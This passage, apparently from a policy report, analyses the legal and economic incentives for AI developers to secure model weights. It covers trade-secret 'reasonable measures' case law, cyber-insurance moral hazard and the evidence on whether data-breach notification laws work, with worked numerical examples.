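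## The reasonable-measures requirement as a check on neglect

Trade-secret statutes protect only information that its owner took reasonable measures to keep secret, so a developer that guards its weights too poorly has no trade-secret claim if they are stolen. This requirement addresses moral hazard in an unusual way, because the law does not usually make people try to protect themselves before they go to court. Lichtman points out, for example, that a lender can ask a court for a borrower's collateral without first trying to repossess it. How well the requirement prevents neglect depends on how much security judges demand, which depends partly on what they think the requirement is for.

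### Rockwell's drawings

Rockwell made printing presses for newspapers and sold replacement parts for them. It hired outside machine shops to make some parts, so it had to give them drawings showing the dimensions, materials and methods of manufacture. Two employees with access to the drawings, Fleck and Peloso, later worked for a competitor, DEV, where Fleck was president. Rockwell had fired Peloso after a guard caught him taking drawings out of the plant. When Rockwell sued in 1984, it found 100 of its drawings in DEV's possession. DEV claimed that customers or machine shops had supplied them lawfully, but could not show which ones.

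Rockwell kept its drawings in a vault, in a building that only authorised employees could enter. Its 200 engineers and all its machine shops had to sign confidentiality agreements. But engineers and shops could make copies, and Rockwell let shops keep the drawings after finishing a job or failing to win one. Tens of thousands of copies were outside the vault. The trial judge ruled for DEV without a trial, finding that Rockwell had not taken reasonable precautions.

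Posner (1991), who had co-written the economic theory of trade secrets with Friedman and Landes, reversed that ruling for the federal Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit in *Rockwell Graphic Systems, Incorporated v. DEV Industries, Incorporated*. He explained that an owner's precautions are evidence that a competitor obtained the secret wrongfully, because a competitor is unlikely to obtain a well-guarded secret honestly. They are also evidence that the secret is valuable, since an owner with a lot to lose would pay to protect it. He added that an owner that has let its secret into the public domain would get a windfall if it could collect damages from a thief who could have obtained the same information lawfully.

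These reasons do not justify requiring much security for model weights. Nobody acquires several terabytes of secret weights by honest accident, and the cost of training shows that they are valuable. The windfall argument applies only if the weights are already available elsewhere.

Posner suggested deciding how much precaution is enough by asking whether more security would have been worth its cost, including lost productivity. If Rockwell had banned copying, its engineers would have had to share a single drawing, and it might have had to stop using outside shops. He therefore concluded that "perfect security is not optimum security", and he thought a jury could reasonably find that Rockwell had done enough.

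### Other reasons for the rule

Lichtman agrees that precautions provide evidence of theft, and adds that they show which information the owner considers worth protecting. Otherwise, companies would constantly fight over who had learned what from whom. He notes that a public register of secrets could also identify this information if registering were expensive enough to make owners choose what to list. He gives little weight to the most obvious reason for the rule, that it makes owners careful, because he doubts they need much encouragement to protect themselves.

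Some scholars consider the required precautions wasteful. Lemley, in *Trade Secrets as IP Rights*, replies that legal rights over information need some limit, or people would hesitate to use any idea they had not developed themselves. Secrecy provides that limit and helps sort inventions between patents and trade-secret law. An inventor whose product reveals how it works can't rely on secrecy and has to consider a patent, which requires publication. Model weights can stay on a private server, so this reasoning favors protecting them as trade secrets, but it doesn't establish how secure the server should be.

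Lemley also notes that an owner has to buy physical protection for every secret but needs a lawyer only for stolen ones. Requiring precautions for every secret therefore gives up some of the savings the law is meant to produce. Lemley accepts, however, that physical protection may be cheaper than the law when it covers many secrets at once. The same secure servers can protect several models, so the lost savings matter less for weights.

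The reasonable-measures requirement fits best with the theory in *The Economic Structure of Trade Secret Law* that trade-secret law exists to discourage inefficient self-help. On Chiang's view, the word "reasonable" could separate the precautions owners should still take from those the law is meant to replace.

### Contributory negligence and deductibles

The rule resembles contributory negligence, under which an injured person who was partly to blame recovers nothing, though many states now reduce the award instead. Both rules give potential victims a reason to be careful, because carelessness could forfeit the whole claim. But unlike most drivers who hit careless pedestrians, a thief may choose a company because its carelessness would defeat its lawsuit.

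An insurance deductible makes even a careful policyholder bear part of each loss. By contrast, a developer can claim its whole loss if it passes the reasonable-measures test and nothing if it fails.

In the compensation example from the previous section, the developer recovers $750 million of a $1,000 million loss in court, and the law deters no thieves. The developer effectively has a $250 million deductible, so it spends only $20 million a year on security, and the chance of theft is 12%. If it could claim the $750 million only after spending $50 million on security, it would spend the $50 million, and the chance would fall to 6%. A deductible could achieve this only if the developer bore the entire loss.

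### What courts accept

Courts have no fixed list of required measures. Slaby, Chapman and O'Hara (1989), in *Trade Secret Protection*, conclude from the cases that an owner's efforts must be rigorous enough to force a competitor to use improper means. The efforts don't have to stop a competitor who is willing to use such means.

Some owners clearly fail the requirement. The motor manufacturer Electro-Craft lost its trade-secret case in Minnesota's highest court in 1983. Its main plant had seven unlocked entrances, its employees did not wear badges, and it threw away technical drawings without destroying them. It had also invited the public to watch its manufacturing processes at an open house. According to Slaby and colleagues, an owner is also sure to fail if it takes no special precautions for fear of drawing attention to the secret.

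The law firm Ciresi Conlin writes in Chambers' *USA* (2026) that Minnesota courts now ask, among other things, whether the owner has a confidentiality policy, shares information only with people who need it, requires suitable contracts, and uses physical and technical safeguards. The answers often depend on disputed facts, so judges may have to leave the issue for trial.

Signed agreements seem to matter most for passing the reasonable-measures test. *A Statistical Analysis of Trade Secret Litigation in Federal Courts* (Almeling, Snyder and colleagues, 2011) estimated that agreements with employees multiplied the odds of passing by almost 25, and agreements with business partners by almost 43. Restricting access to certain people multiplied them by more than 18. The researchers warn that these figures may be inflated. *New Article on Trade Secret Litigation in State Courts Released* (2011)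 summarises a companion study, in which only these two kinds of agreement predicted success.

An agreement alone may still not be enough. Law360's *'Reasonable Measures' For Protecting Trade Secrets* (2019), by lawyers at Winston & Strawn, describes several cases in which owners lost because they had done nothing more. In 2018 a federal court in Illinois dismissed a claim because the company had protected its supposed secrets the same way as the rest of its internal information. Other owners lost partly because they had not cut off departing employees' access or asked them to delete files.

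Passwords and other computer controls are becoming more important. Almeling and colleagues found them in 4% of older cases and 13% of cases from 2008, and concluded that courts now expect to see them. Gershenson and Pope (2026), in *USA*, a chapter on Massachusetts in the Chambers guide, think that companies with public-facing AI models may soon need more than "ordinary NDA-and-password hygiene". (An NDA is a non-disclosure agreement.)

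Gershenson and Pope give the example of a lawsuit by OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, over the hidden instructions that govern its model. A competitor, Pathway, allegedly used a healthcare provider's identification number to get access, ignored the terms of use and extracted the instructions. OpenEvidence says it had trained the model to resist such attacks and also relied on encryption, employee agreements and physical security. Gershenson and Pope expect defendants in similar cases to argue that requiring an easily obtained number does little to keep people out. A developer's weights are easier to defend in court, because customers can use a model without any access to the file that contains them.

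### How often owners lose

Almeling and colleagues coded 394 federal cases from 1950 to 2008. In 37% of them, courts decided whether the owner's measures were reasonable. They found the measures adequate in 22% of the older cases and inadequate in 14%. In the more recent cases, the figures were 26% and 6%. When courts ruled on the question, owners therefore lost about two times in five in the older cases and one time in five in the recent ones.

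Inadequate measures contribute to a larger share of owners' losses later in a case. They were a reason for 12% of the decisions that refused an owner early relief, such as a preliminary injunction, and for 30% of the decisions that ruled for defendants without a trial. The researchers think this is probably because discovery lets defendants examine the owner's security. If no outsider has audited a developer's security, a lawsuit could be the first time a hostile expert studies it closely.

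Law360, using data from the legal analytics company Lex Machina, reports that courts found inadequate measures in 11% of contested cases from 2009 to 2018. The figure is not directly comparable with the older study's, but both suggest that the test is a real obstacle that most litigants overcome.

The figures are weak evidence of how many companies have poor security, because owners that expect to fail the test may not sue, and many that do sue settle before a judge decides. Winston & Strawn's *Trade Secret Litigation Report Highlights the Importance of Proactive Protection Measures* counts more than 1,000 permanent injunctions by consent over a decade, compared with 147 that courts granted on the merits. It also lists inadequate protection among the reasons courts refuse early injunctions, which are the most useful remedy for stolen weights.

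### Reasonable measures and SL3

A developer could probably pass the legal test while remaining far below SL3, which RAND designed to stop organised criminals and malicious insiders. The test mainly requires owners to block honest ways of learning a secret, and there are few honest ways to obtain weights stored on a private server. Confidentiality agreements, individual passwords and a short list of people with access might be enough. Rockwell was allowed to pursue its claim even though 200 engineers could copy its drawings, whereas SL3 includes software that lets staff use the weights without copying them.

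Courts could still expect more from a frontier developer than from a manufacturer of printing presses. A model that cost $2 billion justifies more protection than a drawing of a machine part, and the developer knows that capable thieves want it. A defendant's expert witness could also go through RAND's list of 262 controls and ask why the developer had left out a cheap one that its competitors used. The developer would have a good answer if the omitted control was expensive or designed to stop a different kind of thief from the defendant.

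Publishing a high standard can also create a legal risk for the developer. In another Illinois case, a court ruled against a company that had a policy of labelling all its secrets but had not labelled the stolen ones. Similarly, if a developer promised SL3 and fell behind schedule, a defendant might quote the developer's own plan against it in court, which would give developers a reason to promise less.

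Sachdev (2025), in *"Reasonable [Cybersecurity] Measures" for Digital Trade Secrets*, proposes a more specific test. It starts with three questions about risk: how valuable the secret is, where and how the owner stores it, and who might want access. The answers, along with industry standards, help determine which cybersecurity measures were reasonable. Sachdev developed the framework from marketing examples, such as customer lists and pricing plans, but expects it to work for most digital secrets.

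Under this test, the value of a frontier developer's weights and the power of its enemies would both be reasons to require stronger security. The test would also give judges and juries a clearer basis for their decision. The federal statute does not define reasonable measures, and Sachdev quotes an appeals court's complaint that it gives "scant guidance". But the proposal is still about protecting the owner's secret, and does not directly account for the harm a theft would do to other people.

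### How much the rule could make a developer spend

Making legal protection conditional on security could have a large effect. In the baseline example, trade-secret law deters three quarters of thieves, which lowers the developer's security spending from $50 million a year to $20 million and its total cost from $110 million to $50 million.

Suppose the developer gets the law's protection only if it spends at least m million dollars a year, and thieves know whether it has done so. If m is 20 or more, the developer's total cost when it spends exactly m is:

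m + 900 / (10 + m)

The developer will comply if this is no more than 110, its cost without the law. The two are equal when m is 50 + √2,700, or about 102. The table shows how the developer responds to different minimums, in millions of dollars a year.

| Minimum spending | Actual spending | Chance of theft | Developer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 3% | 50 |
| 50 | 50 | 1.5% | 65 |
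| 80 | 80 | 1% | 90 |
| 102 | 102 | 0.8% | 110 |
| 110 | 50 | 6% | 110 |

If the minimum for security spending is $50 million, the developer doesn't cut its budget when the law takes effect, and it still saves $45 million a year. A minimum of $102 million makes it spend about twice as much as it would without the law, which cancels out everything the law saves it. Above that, the developer gives up its legal protection and goes back to spending $50 million, and the chance of theft rises from 0.8% to 6%.

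The highest minimum level of security that the developer would accept is best for society if a theft would cost the developer and outsiders about $14 billion in total. If a theft would cost more, the law can't get the developer to pay for the best level of security, because legal protection isn't worth enough to the developer to justify the expense.

The assumption that thieves know whether the developer has complied matters because, if they stay away regardless, a developer that ignores the minimum loses only its chance of compensation. If it expects to recover 6% of its loss, as in the earlier example of an uncertain lawsuit, it would comply only if the minimum were about $27 million or less. Employees may know whether their company follows its own security rules, so the condition could work better for thefts by insiders than by strangers.

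### Where the check fails

A judge examines a developer's security only after a theft, when the gap the thief used is easy to see. Slaby and colleagues warn that courts judge past efforts using knowledge gained since. A developer may therefore have to guess what a court will think, several years from now, of its defences against an attack method nobody has used yet.

This uncertainty can lead to too much spending or too little. Suppose the developer in the example thinks the minimum is equally likely to be $30 million or $60 million. It will spend $60 million to be safe. If the possibilities are instead $30 million and $80 million, meeting the stricter standard costs too much, so the developer spends about $37 million and accepts a 50% chance of losing its protection.

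Gershenson and Pope worry that owners could overspend in an arms race, where they must keep improving their protection as AI makes more information easy to obtain. They accept that this might deter some theft, but warn that it could divert money from producing valuable information. A higher legal standard could then recreate the waste that trade-secret law is supposed to prevent. Their concern is most convincing for ordinary business secrets, since extra protection for model weights may also benefit outsiders.

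Courts could instead set the standard too low to make any difference. If a court applied Posner's test to the baseline example and counted only the developer's loss, it would find that security spending above $20 million was not worth the cost, and the developer would already spend $20 million. To justify a $50 million minimum with the law in place, the court would have to count a loss to society of $4 billion. Posner did not say in his opinion that courts should include outsiders' losses, and outsiders are not usually in court to argue for it.

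A developer can also meet the reasonable-measures standard with measures that do more to persuade a court than to prevent theft. A signed confidentiality agreement is cheap and useful in court, but it won't stop a foreign intelligence service from copying the weights. If the only likely thief is a foreign state, the developer has little reason to worry about losing a claim it could not enforce anyway.

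When a careless developer fails the reasonable-measures test, the thief benefits. In the earlier example of a rival running a stolen model with weak safeguards, an injunction after three months saved outsiders $900 million. If the developer loses because its security was poor, a court can't grant that injunction under trade-secret law, and the rival can keep using the model. The developer's neglect then harms outsiders twice, by making the theft easier and by blocking the injunction. A security duty owed to the state could penalise the developer without giving the thief a defence.

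If a developer fails the reasonable-measures test, prosecutors may still charge the thief with computer fraud, and the developer can still sue a former employee for breaking a confidentiality agreement. But neither option helps much against a rival that received the weights from someone else, so failing the test would do the most damage in that situation.

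## Evidence from cyber insurance

A company with cyber insurance can recover some of its losses from a hack, including investigators' fees, legal fees and lost business, without suing anyone. The hacker pays nothing, so cyber insurance is a useful test of the compensation effect on its own. If companies neglect security once an insurer covers their losses, AI developers might do the same when they expect to recover damages.

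### Premiums that depend on care

In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker showed that insurance can encourage or discourage precautions, depending on whether its price reflects them. In the website Healthcare Economist's summary of the reasoning, a fair price for each dollar of net cover is p / (1 − p), where p is the chance of a loss. If precautions cut that chance from 20% to 10%, the fair price falls from 25 cents to about 11 cents, which gives the owner a reason to take them.

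An insured owner may take more care than an uninsured one. An owner who buys a lock and is burgled anyway loses the price of the lock as well as the stolen goods, so a risk-averse owner without insurance might prefer to save the money. But if the insurer cannot observe precautions, the premium is the same with or without them, and insurance usually discourages them.

In the baseline example, a theft costs the developer $1,000 million. The table shows what happens if an insurer covers 75% of the loss and charges a premium equal to its average payout. Amounts are in millions of dollars a year, and the total includes the developer's uninsured losses.

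| Insurance | Security spending | Chance of theft | Premium | Developer's average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 6% | 0 | 110 |
| Premium depends on security | 50 | 6% | 45 | 110 |
| Premium ignores security | 20 | 12% | 90 | 140 |

In the last row, the developer cuts its security spending because it can't lower its premium by being careful. The insurer expects this and charges for the extra thefts, so the developer pays $30 million a year more than it would without insurance. It will buy the policy only if avoiding a sudden large loss is worth that much to it.

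This helps explain a result in *Competitive Cyber-Insurance and Internet Security*, in which Shetty and colleagues modelled insurers that compete for customers on a shared network. If the insurers can't observe each customer's security, there is usually no workable insurance market. Where one exists, policies cover only a small part of the damage, and the network is less secure than it would be without insurance.

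Better observation might solve only part of the problem. The follow-up paper, *Can Competitive Insurers Improve Network Security?*, deals with users whose weak security endangers others, like the airlines in Kunreuther and Heal's example. An insurer has little reason to charge its customer for harm to a rival insurer's customers or to people with no insurance.

### What insurers can see

Insurers usually learn about a company's security from its own answers to a questionnaire. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, by Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, examines how American insurers write policies and set prices. Woods and Moore report in *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?* that the study covered 235 regulatory filings, and that the 44 application forms among them collected "only very rudimentary information" about technical infrastructure.

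Many of the prices could not have rewarded good security. Woods and Moore report that 45% of the pricing formulas did not include security at all. *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies* (Schneier, 2017) quotes a passage from the study that describes many flat rates based only on expected losses, although more sophisticated insurers used answers about security controls.

Woods and Moore also interviewed nine underwriters in the Lloyd's of London market. Large clients often answered questions at a meeting or over the phone instead of filling in the application form, and some questions went unanswered. One underwriter thought a company could buy cover without naming the suppliers it depended on.

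Insurers can also scan a customer's systems from outside. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance-industry think tank, warns that these scans give only a partial picture and must be combined with information about internal systems. A scan might find an unpatched web server at an AI developer, but it would not show how many employees can copy the weights.

Even an accurate inspection becomes outdated if the customer later relaxes its security. *Digital Adoption and Cyber Security* (2025), a study of Canadian businesses, describes the worry that firms will invest less in security once they are insured. Insurers have responded by adding more requirements to their contracts but can only partly verify compliance, as *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) points out.

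### Why the early market rewarded so little care

The underwriters Woods and Moore interviewed offered discounts for good security, but the discounts were small and reflected an overall impression of the company. Most security controls cost far more than they save in premiums. The Geneva Association gives the example of a company that could save $10,000 on its premium by spending $100,000 on security. A saving of that size would rarely persuade a company to spend the money, especially if its policy paid at most $100,000.

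Insurers also rarely made payment conditional on continued care. In one exception, Columbia Casualty refused to pay Cottage Health System. Cottage had allegedly left computers on factory settings and used software too old to receive security updates, despite claiming otherwise in its application. Woods and Moore write that people in the industry widely thought Cottage should have negotiated the terms requiring continued care out of its policy.

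Brokers, who arrange insurance for companies, helped keep standards low by steering customers towards insurers with the least demanding applications. Their commission was usually a percentage of the premium, so they earned more from negotiating broader cover than a cheaper policy with stricter security obligations.

Woods and Moore were more positive about the help that insurers provide after a breach. Investigators and lawyers can reduce the loss that the insurer has to cover. *Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services* finds, in a model, that insurance usually reduces prevention but increases the effort to limit damage afterwards. That effort is less useful after a theft of weights.

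Later assessments have also been sceptical. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025) finds that most policies encourage companies to manage the consequences of an attack rather than prevent one. Talesh's *Insuring Cyberinsecurity* (2025), which draws on interviews, observation and industry documents, argues that insurers' risk-management services are "largely symbolic" and make companies look responsible without much improving their security.

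### After the ransomware losses

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. Woods argues in *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance* that for about two decades the market favoured insurers with low prices and lax standards, and that ransomware losses ended this. Careful insurers could then compete by judging risks more accurately and pushing customers towards better security.

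*Ahead of the Breach* (Oyima-Antseleve, 2023) cites 2021 figures showing that 74% of organisations faced higher cyber insurance premiums, 43% had higher deductibles and 10% received less cover. Higher deductibles and less cover give a company more reason to be careful, even if the insurer never inspects anything, because the company bears more of its own losses.

Insurers also began to demand more. The Geneva Association describes an airport that could not get cover, partly because it lacked multifactor authentication for remote access. It also cites a survey by the security company Sophos in which 76% of companies had invested more in security to apply for insurance. In a survey by another security company, Delinea, about 96% had bought at least one security product before their cover was approved. FIR Risk's *When Insurance Becomes a Security Tool* summarises a healthcare study in which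 eight out of ten respondents had adopted security practices because underwriters required them.

These surveys suggest that insurers can influence what companies buy. But Sophos and Delinea sell security products, so they have a commercial interest in the findings, and companies that buy a product to qualify for insurance may not keep using it properly. None of the three figures shows that breaches became less common.

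*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that the best-performing 25% of large American cyber insurers had loss ratios (the share of premiums that goes to claims and related costs) that averaged 29% below the market's over eight years. The paper argues that accurate pricing alone can't explain the gap, and that careful selection of customers, required controls and security advice must also have helped. But careful selection lowers an insurer's losses without making any customer safer. The top 25% also beats the average by definition, and part of its lead may be luck.

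### Whether insured companies become careless

Comparing insured and uninsured companies at one point in time is not enough to show that insurance causes carelessness, because companies that expect to be attacked have more reason to buy it. Economists call this adverse selection. Suppose 12% of insured companies suffer a breach each year, compared with 8% of uninsured ones. If the insured companies already had a 12% rate before they bought insurance, adverse selection explains the difference. If their rate rose from 8% to 12% afterwards, reduced care is a more likely explanation.

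Simple comparisons have given contradictory results. Oyima-Antseleve studied the 1,500 large and medium-sized American companies in a stock index, using security scores from October 2022 to October 2023, and found that insured companies tended to be riskier and more prone to attack. However, Forrester's *The State Of Cyber Insurance, 2025* reports fewer breaches among companies with a standalone cyber policy, though those companies may have been better run.

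Oyima-Antseleve also found that as their risk rose, some uninsured companies spent more on technology, while insured companies did not increase their spending significantly. The paper concludes that insurance is replacing security. But companies rarely publish their technology budgets, so the paper used research spending and general overheads as stand-ins. A company could double its security budget with little visible effect on either.

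The companies' managers may be careless for reasons unrelated to insurance. Erkan-Barlow and Wells-Dietel (2023) reviewed the literature and found that managers have an incentive to postpone spending on data security in order to meet investors' earnings expectations.

A 2025 study by Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen, which the Geneva Association summarises, comes closer to separating the two explanations. Ning combined a large American broker's insurance records from 2019 to 2022 with data on cyber incidents and outside security scores. The study found evidence of adverse selection, as riskier companies were more likely to buy insurance and companies became more interested in it after an incident or a fall in their score.

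Ning found no evidence that companies became riskier after buying insurance, whether measured by security scores or by the likelihood of an incident. The scores also appeared to have no meaningful effect on premiums. Insurers controlled their exposure mainly by capping the cover, especially for large companies.

*MythBusters*, a 2026 study by the insurance broker Marsh with researchers from St. Gallen, found no statistically significant rise in ransomware attacks after companies bought cyber insurance. It used more than ten years of records on Marsh clients with revenue below $1 billion. The study matched companies that had similar trends in risk before any of them bought cyber insurance, then compared buyers with non-buyers afterwards, controlling for year, industry, location, revenue and number of employees.

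This result also bears on the concern that criminals might target insured companies because they expect an insurer to pay the ransom. But Marsh goes too far in concluding that insurance "does not increase ransomware risk", because a study with imprecise estimates can miss a real increase. Marsh also sells insurance, so it has an interest in this conclusion. And ransomware is a poor stand-in for the theft of a secret, which a company may never notice.

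The evidence therefore supports adverse selection more clearly than carelessness. But it is thin, because the two studies that followed companies over time both involved St. Gallen and a large broker's data, and may overlap. Buying insurance could also leave a company's overall risk unchanged if the policy makes the company less worried about losses but the insurer requires it to install better controls.

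### Insurers and courts

It matters which explanation is right, because a court doesn't require better controls before a theft. Insurance and trade-secret remedies differ in several other ways:

| | Cyber insurance | Trade-secret lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| When someone checks the owner's security | Before the policy starts, and often at renewal | After the theft, if the case gets that far |
| What poor security can cost the owner | A refusal of cover, new requirements or sometimes a higher premium | The whole claim |
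| Limit on payment | The policy's cap and exclusions | What the owner can prove and the defendant can pay |
| Need to find the thief | Usually none | The owner must identify someone to sue |
| Who pays | The insurer, using premiums | The wrongdoer |
| Effect on thieves | None, or possibly some encouragement | Deterrence, if they fear a lawsuit |

Insurers have tools for limiting moral hazard that courts lack, which is the clearest reason for caution in applying the insurance evidence to courts. A developer whose security gets worse does not pay more for trade-secret protection. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the worst moral hazard comes from national compensation funds, such as the American fund for oil spills. That fund's main income is a fixed tax on each barrel, so a careful oil company pays the same rate as a careless one. Trade-secret damages have a similar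 weakness, although they can also deter theft.

Courts can enforce the reasonable-measures requirement, and owners can't ask a broker to negotiate it away. But Woods and Moore give a reason to doubt how well such conditions work. After major thefts of payment-card data, investigators nearly always find that the company had broken the card industry's security rules. Companies therefore expect a penalty after any breach, so they have less reason to pay for full compliance. A developer might similarly doubt that any security it could afford would satisfy a judge after a theft.

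Coverage caps make insurance more like a real trade-secret lawsuit than the table suggests. If the developer's policy covered at most $100 million of its $1,000 million loss, and the premium didn't depend on its security, the developer would spend $47 million a year on security instead of $50 million. The chance of theft would rise only from 6% to 6.3%. A lawsuit in which the developer expected to recover 6% of its loss would have about the same effect. If caps are the main reason insured companies remain careful, the finding probably also applies to developers that expect to recover little in court.

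Cover is not always so limited. Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (2026) reports that the broker Willis examined 5,500 claims and concluded that insurance adequately covered more than 95% of average data-breach losses. The Geneva Association reports that payouts to smaller companies average close to 70% of the cost of an incident. Researchers could compare companies that have such generous cover with otherwise similar companies that have low caps. If only the generously insured companies let their security slip, caps would explain why other insured companies stay careful better than insurers' requirements would.

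### Stolen weights and attacks by states

Developers may currently be unable to insure the largest part of their loss from a theft of weights. Oyima-Antseleve lists theft of intellectual property among losses that are hard to quantify and insure. The Geneva Association adds that insurers may have limited insight into a customer's intangible assets. A policy might pay for investigators and lawyers after a theft, but a developer can't count on it to replace the profits the weights would have earned.

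Weights are especially hard to price. The developer knows what they cost to train, but their market value depends on how soon rivals catch up. Few developers own anything comparable, so an insurer can't spread the risk across thousands of similar customers. It also has no past claims for stolen frontier weights from which to estimate the chance of theft.

Policies also typically exclude state-sponsored attacks, war and terrorism. Insurers exclude state-sponsored attacks because the losses could be enormous and it is hard to prove who was responsible. The Geneva Association, citing the policy scholar Josephine Wolff, notes that some insurers may cover hostile cyber activity that does not count as war.

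The 2017 NotPetya attack showed how uncertain war exclusions can be. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion and the food company Mondelez claimed $100 million under their property policies, but their insurers refused to pay, calling the attack an act of war. A New Jersey court ruled for Merck because there had been no formal declaration of war and no armed soldiers were involved. Insurers can respond to such rulings by rewriting their exclusions, so Merck's victory might not help a developer recover the value of stolen weights.

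An exclusion for state attacks preserves only part of a developer's incentive to guard against them. In the earlier example with two threats, a developer with no legal protection spends $50 million on shared controls, and the yearly chance of theft by a state is 1.5%. Suppose the developer buys insurance that covers 75% of the loss from theft by rivals and insiders but none of the loss from theft by states, at a premium that doesn't depend on its security. It would cut its spending to about $30 million, and the chance of theft by a state would rise to 2.3%. If the policy covered state attacks too, the developer would spend $20 million and the chance would be 3%.

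The evidence from cyber insurance is mostly a warning about policies that do not yet exist. If a policy excludes the commercial value of stolen weights, the developer keeps nearly all of its reason to protect them, but the insurer has little reason to inspect the servers that hold them or to demand better security. Requiring AI developers to buy insurance would give insurers a stake in preventing the theft of weights only if the policies covered the resulting loss.

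## Evidence from data-breach laws and lawsuits

Data-breach laws make a company that loses other people's personal data bear some of the harm to them, whereas cyber insurance relieves a company of some of its own losses from a hack. If these laws have improved security, similar ones might give AI developers a reason to prevent the harm that stolen weights could do to others.

### Notices, lawsuits and fines

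Lawmakers can make a company bear the loss from a data breach by requiring it to notify the people whose data it lost, letting those people sue it, or having a regulator fine it for weak security or for failing to disclose the breach.

California passed the first American breach-notification law in 2002. While the bill was before the legislature, hackers broke into a data centre that held information about state officials, including legislators, and its managers waited two months to tell the officials. By 2018 every state had a notification law. Verstraete and Zarsky (2021), in *Optimizing Breach Notification*, note that several federal laws and the European Union's data-protection regulation impose similar duties.

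Without data-breach laws, a company has little reason to protect data whose loss mainly hurts its customers. Customers can't easily punish the company, because they rarely know who leaked their data. In one survey of identity-theft victims, 56% did not know how the thief had got their information. Critics of notification laws reply that businesses already bear about 90% of the cost of identity theft. But those businesses include banks and card issuers, which may have had nothing to do with the breach.

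### Identity theft after the laws

A breach notice can reduce harm by prompting customers to freeze their credit or close accounts. Companies can also be led to improve their security by the prospect of having to send one. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) measured the two effects together, using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from all 50 states between 2002 and 2009. States adopted their laws at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in states with and without a law, controlling for income, unemployment and other kinds of fraud.

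In the working paper, identity theft fell by an average of 5.7% after a state adopted a data-breach law, with a margin of error from 1.7% to 9.8%. The journal version by Romanosky and colleagues gives 6.1%. Both attribute these figures to identity theft caused by breaches, but the complaints they counted covered every kind of identity theft. The working paper's highest estimate is that breaches cause 35% of identity theft. At that share, a 5.7% fall in the total would mean about 16% fewer thefts caused by breaches.

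It is unclear how much of this reduction in identity theft came from better security. Stricter laws, such as those that let customers sue, did not reduce identity theft more than weaker ones. The clearest reduction came about a year after adoption, and the researchers suggest that customers were briefly more careful and then started ignoring the notices. Customers' precautions have no close equivalent for model weights, since nobody can cancel a stolen model the way they can cancel a credit card.

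### Whether companies became more secure

Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, looked at breaches directly, using a public database for 2005 to 2019. They found no decrease in the number of breaches or the number of records lost, even under laws that let residents sue. Identity theft fell between 2005 and 2010, but they found no significant change over the full period.

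A notification law can reduce breaches without reducing the number reported publicly, because it also increases the share that are disclosed. Suppose a law cuts breaches from 100 to 80 but raises the share disclosed from 40% to 50%. The number reported publicly would be 40 both before and after the law.

*Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* also compared states before and after they adopted their laws, but it found significantly fewer breaches afterwards, especially at companies that relied heavily on sensitive customer data. Companies subject to the laws were also more likely to appoint executives who specialised in information technology and to fix weaknesses in their computer controls.

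Another problem with comparing states is that a notification law protects a state's residents wherever the company is based. A national retailer had to obey California's law from 2003 even if its own state had none. Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment*, reduced this problem by studying businesses with mostly local customers, such as restaurants, grocery shops and nursing homes. The study compared those in California with those in states that do not border it.

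Murciano-Goroff used the Internet Archive's records of 213,810 American companies to measure the age of the software that ran their websites. Old software often has flaws that hackers already know about. California's law led companies that used Apache, the most popular web-server program, to run software about ten days newer than they otherwise would have, an improvement of only about 2% on the average age of 19 months. At companies with more than 250 employees, the software was 6.6% to 7.9% newer. The law had no significant effect among users of Microsoft's server, but the records for that server showed only major new versions.

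These changes probably would not have stopped many hacks on their own. Murciano-Goroff estimates that having software 2% newer is associated with about 0.3% lower odds of being hacked, and having software 7.9% newer with about 1.4% lower odds. However, a company that starts updating its website sooner may also have made improvements that outsiders can't see.

### What a breach costs the company

Notification laws can improve security only if companies expect to suffer when customers learn of a breach. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, tested this using the 2014 breach at the American retailer Home Depot. Criminals stole 56 million card numbers over several months, and the company apparently did not notice until a journalist reported it.

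Hydari and colleagues expected customers to leave only if they had somewhere else to shop. They therefore compared 188 Home Depot stores within three miles of a Lowe's, the chain's main rival, with 114 stores that were not. The data covered debit-card payments through one large bank over 20 weeks. Stores near a Lowe's did not lose noticeably more sales than the others, and the researchers conclude that notification laws may be ineffective.

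Their evidence on sales is weaker than this suggests, because the margin of error was about 18% in either direction and the study could have missed a large loss. The estimate for customer visits was more precise, and stores near a rival probably did not lose more than about 5% of their visits relative to the others.

Shareholders seem to react more, at least in recent years. An early study cited by Romanosky and colleagues found that share prices fell by 0.6% on the day a company disclosed a privacy breach, and that the effect was short-lived. But The D&O Diary, a blog on the liability of company directors, reports a study of 176 cyber incidents from 2022 to 2024 in which the affected companies trailed the market by about 5% over three years. For a company worth $100 billion, the first effect would be a brief loss of $600 million, and the second a shortfall of about $5 billion relative to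 the market. It is less certain that the incidents caused the larger effect, because badly managed companies may both suffer more hacks and perform worse for other reasons.

Nanyang Technological University (2026) reports that investors also penalise slow disclosure, because they take it as a sign of weak controls or poor crisis management. A company that has already suffered a breach therefore has a reason to disclose it quickly.

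Legal costs have varied widely. The data broker ChoicePoint paid $26 million in fines and fees after a breach that affected 163,000 people, or about $160 per person. The retailer TJX reported costs of $178 million for a breach of more than 47 million records, or less than $4 per record. One year later, its quarterly profits had risen 47%. As of 2009, some states also had low limits on civil penalties, such as $10,000 in Arizona and Arkansas and $500,000 in Florida, although many states had no limit.

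Companies can also set aside cash to pay for the costs of a breach, such as lawyers and notices, instead of preventing it. According to *Data breaches and corporate liquidity management*, companies held more cash after states passed notification laws, and those that suffered a breach reduced their investment. The finding does not show that these companies neglected security, because they could have saved more cash and bought better protection at the same time.

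### Who gets sued, and who settles

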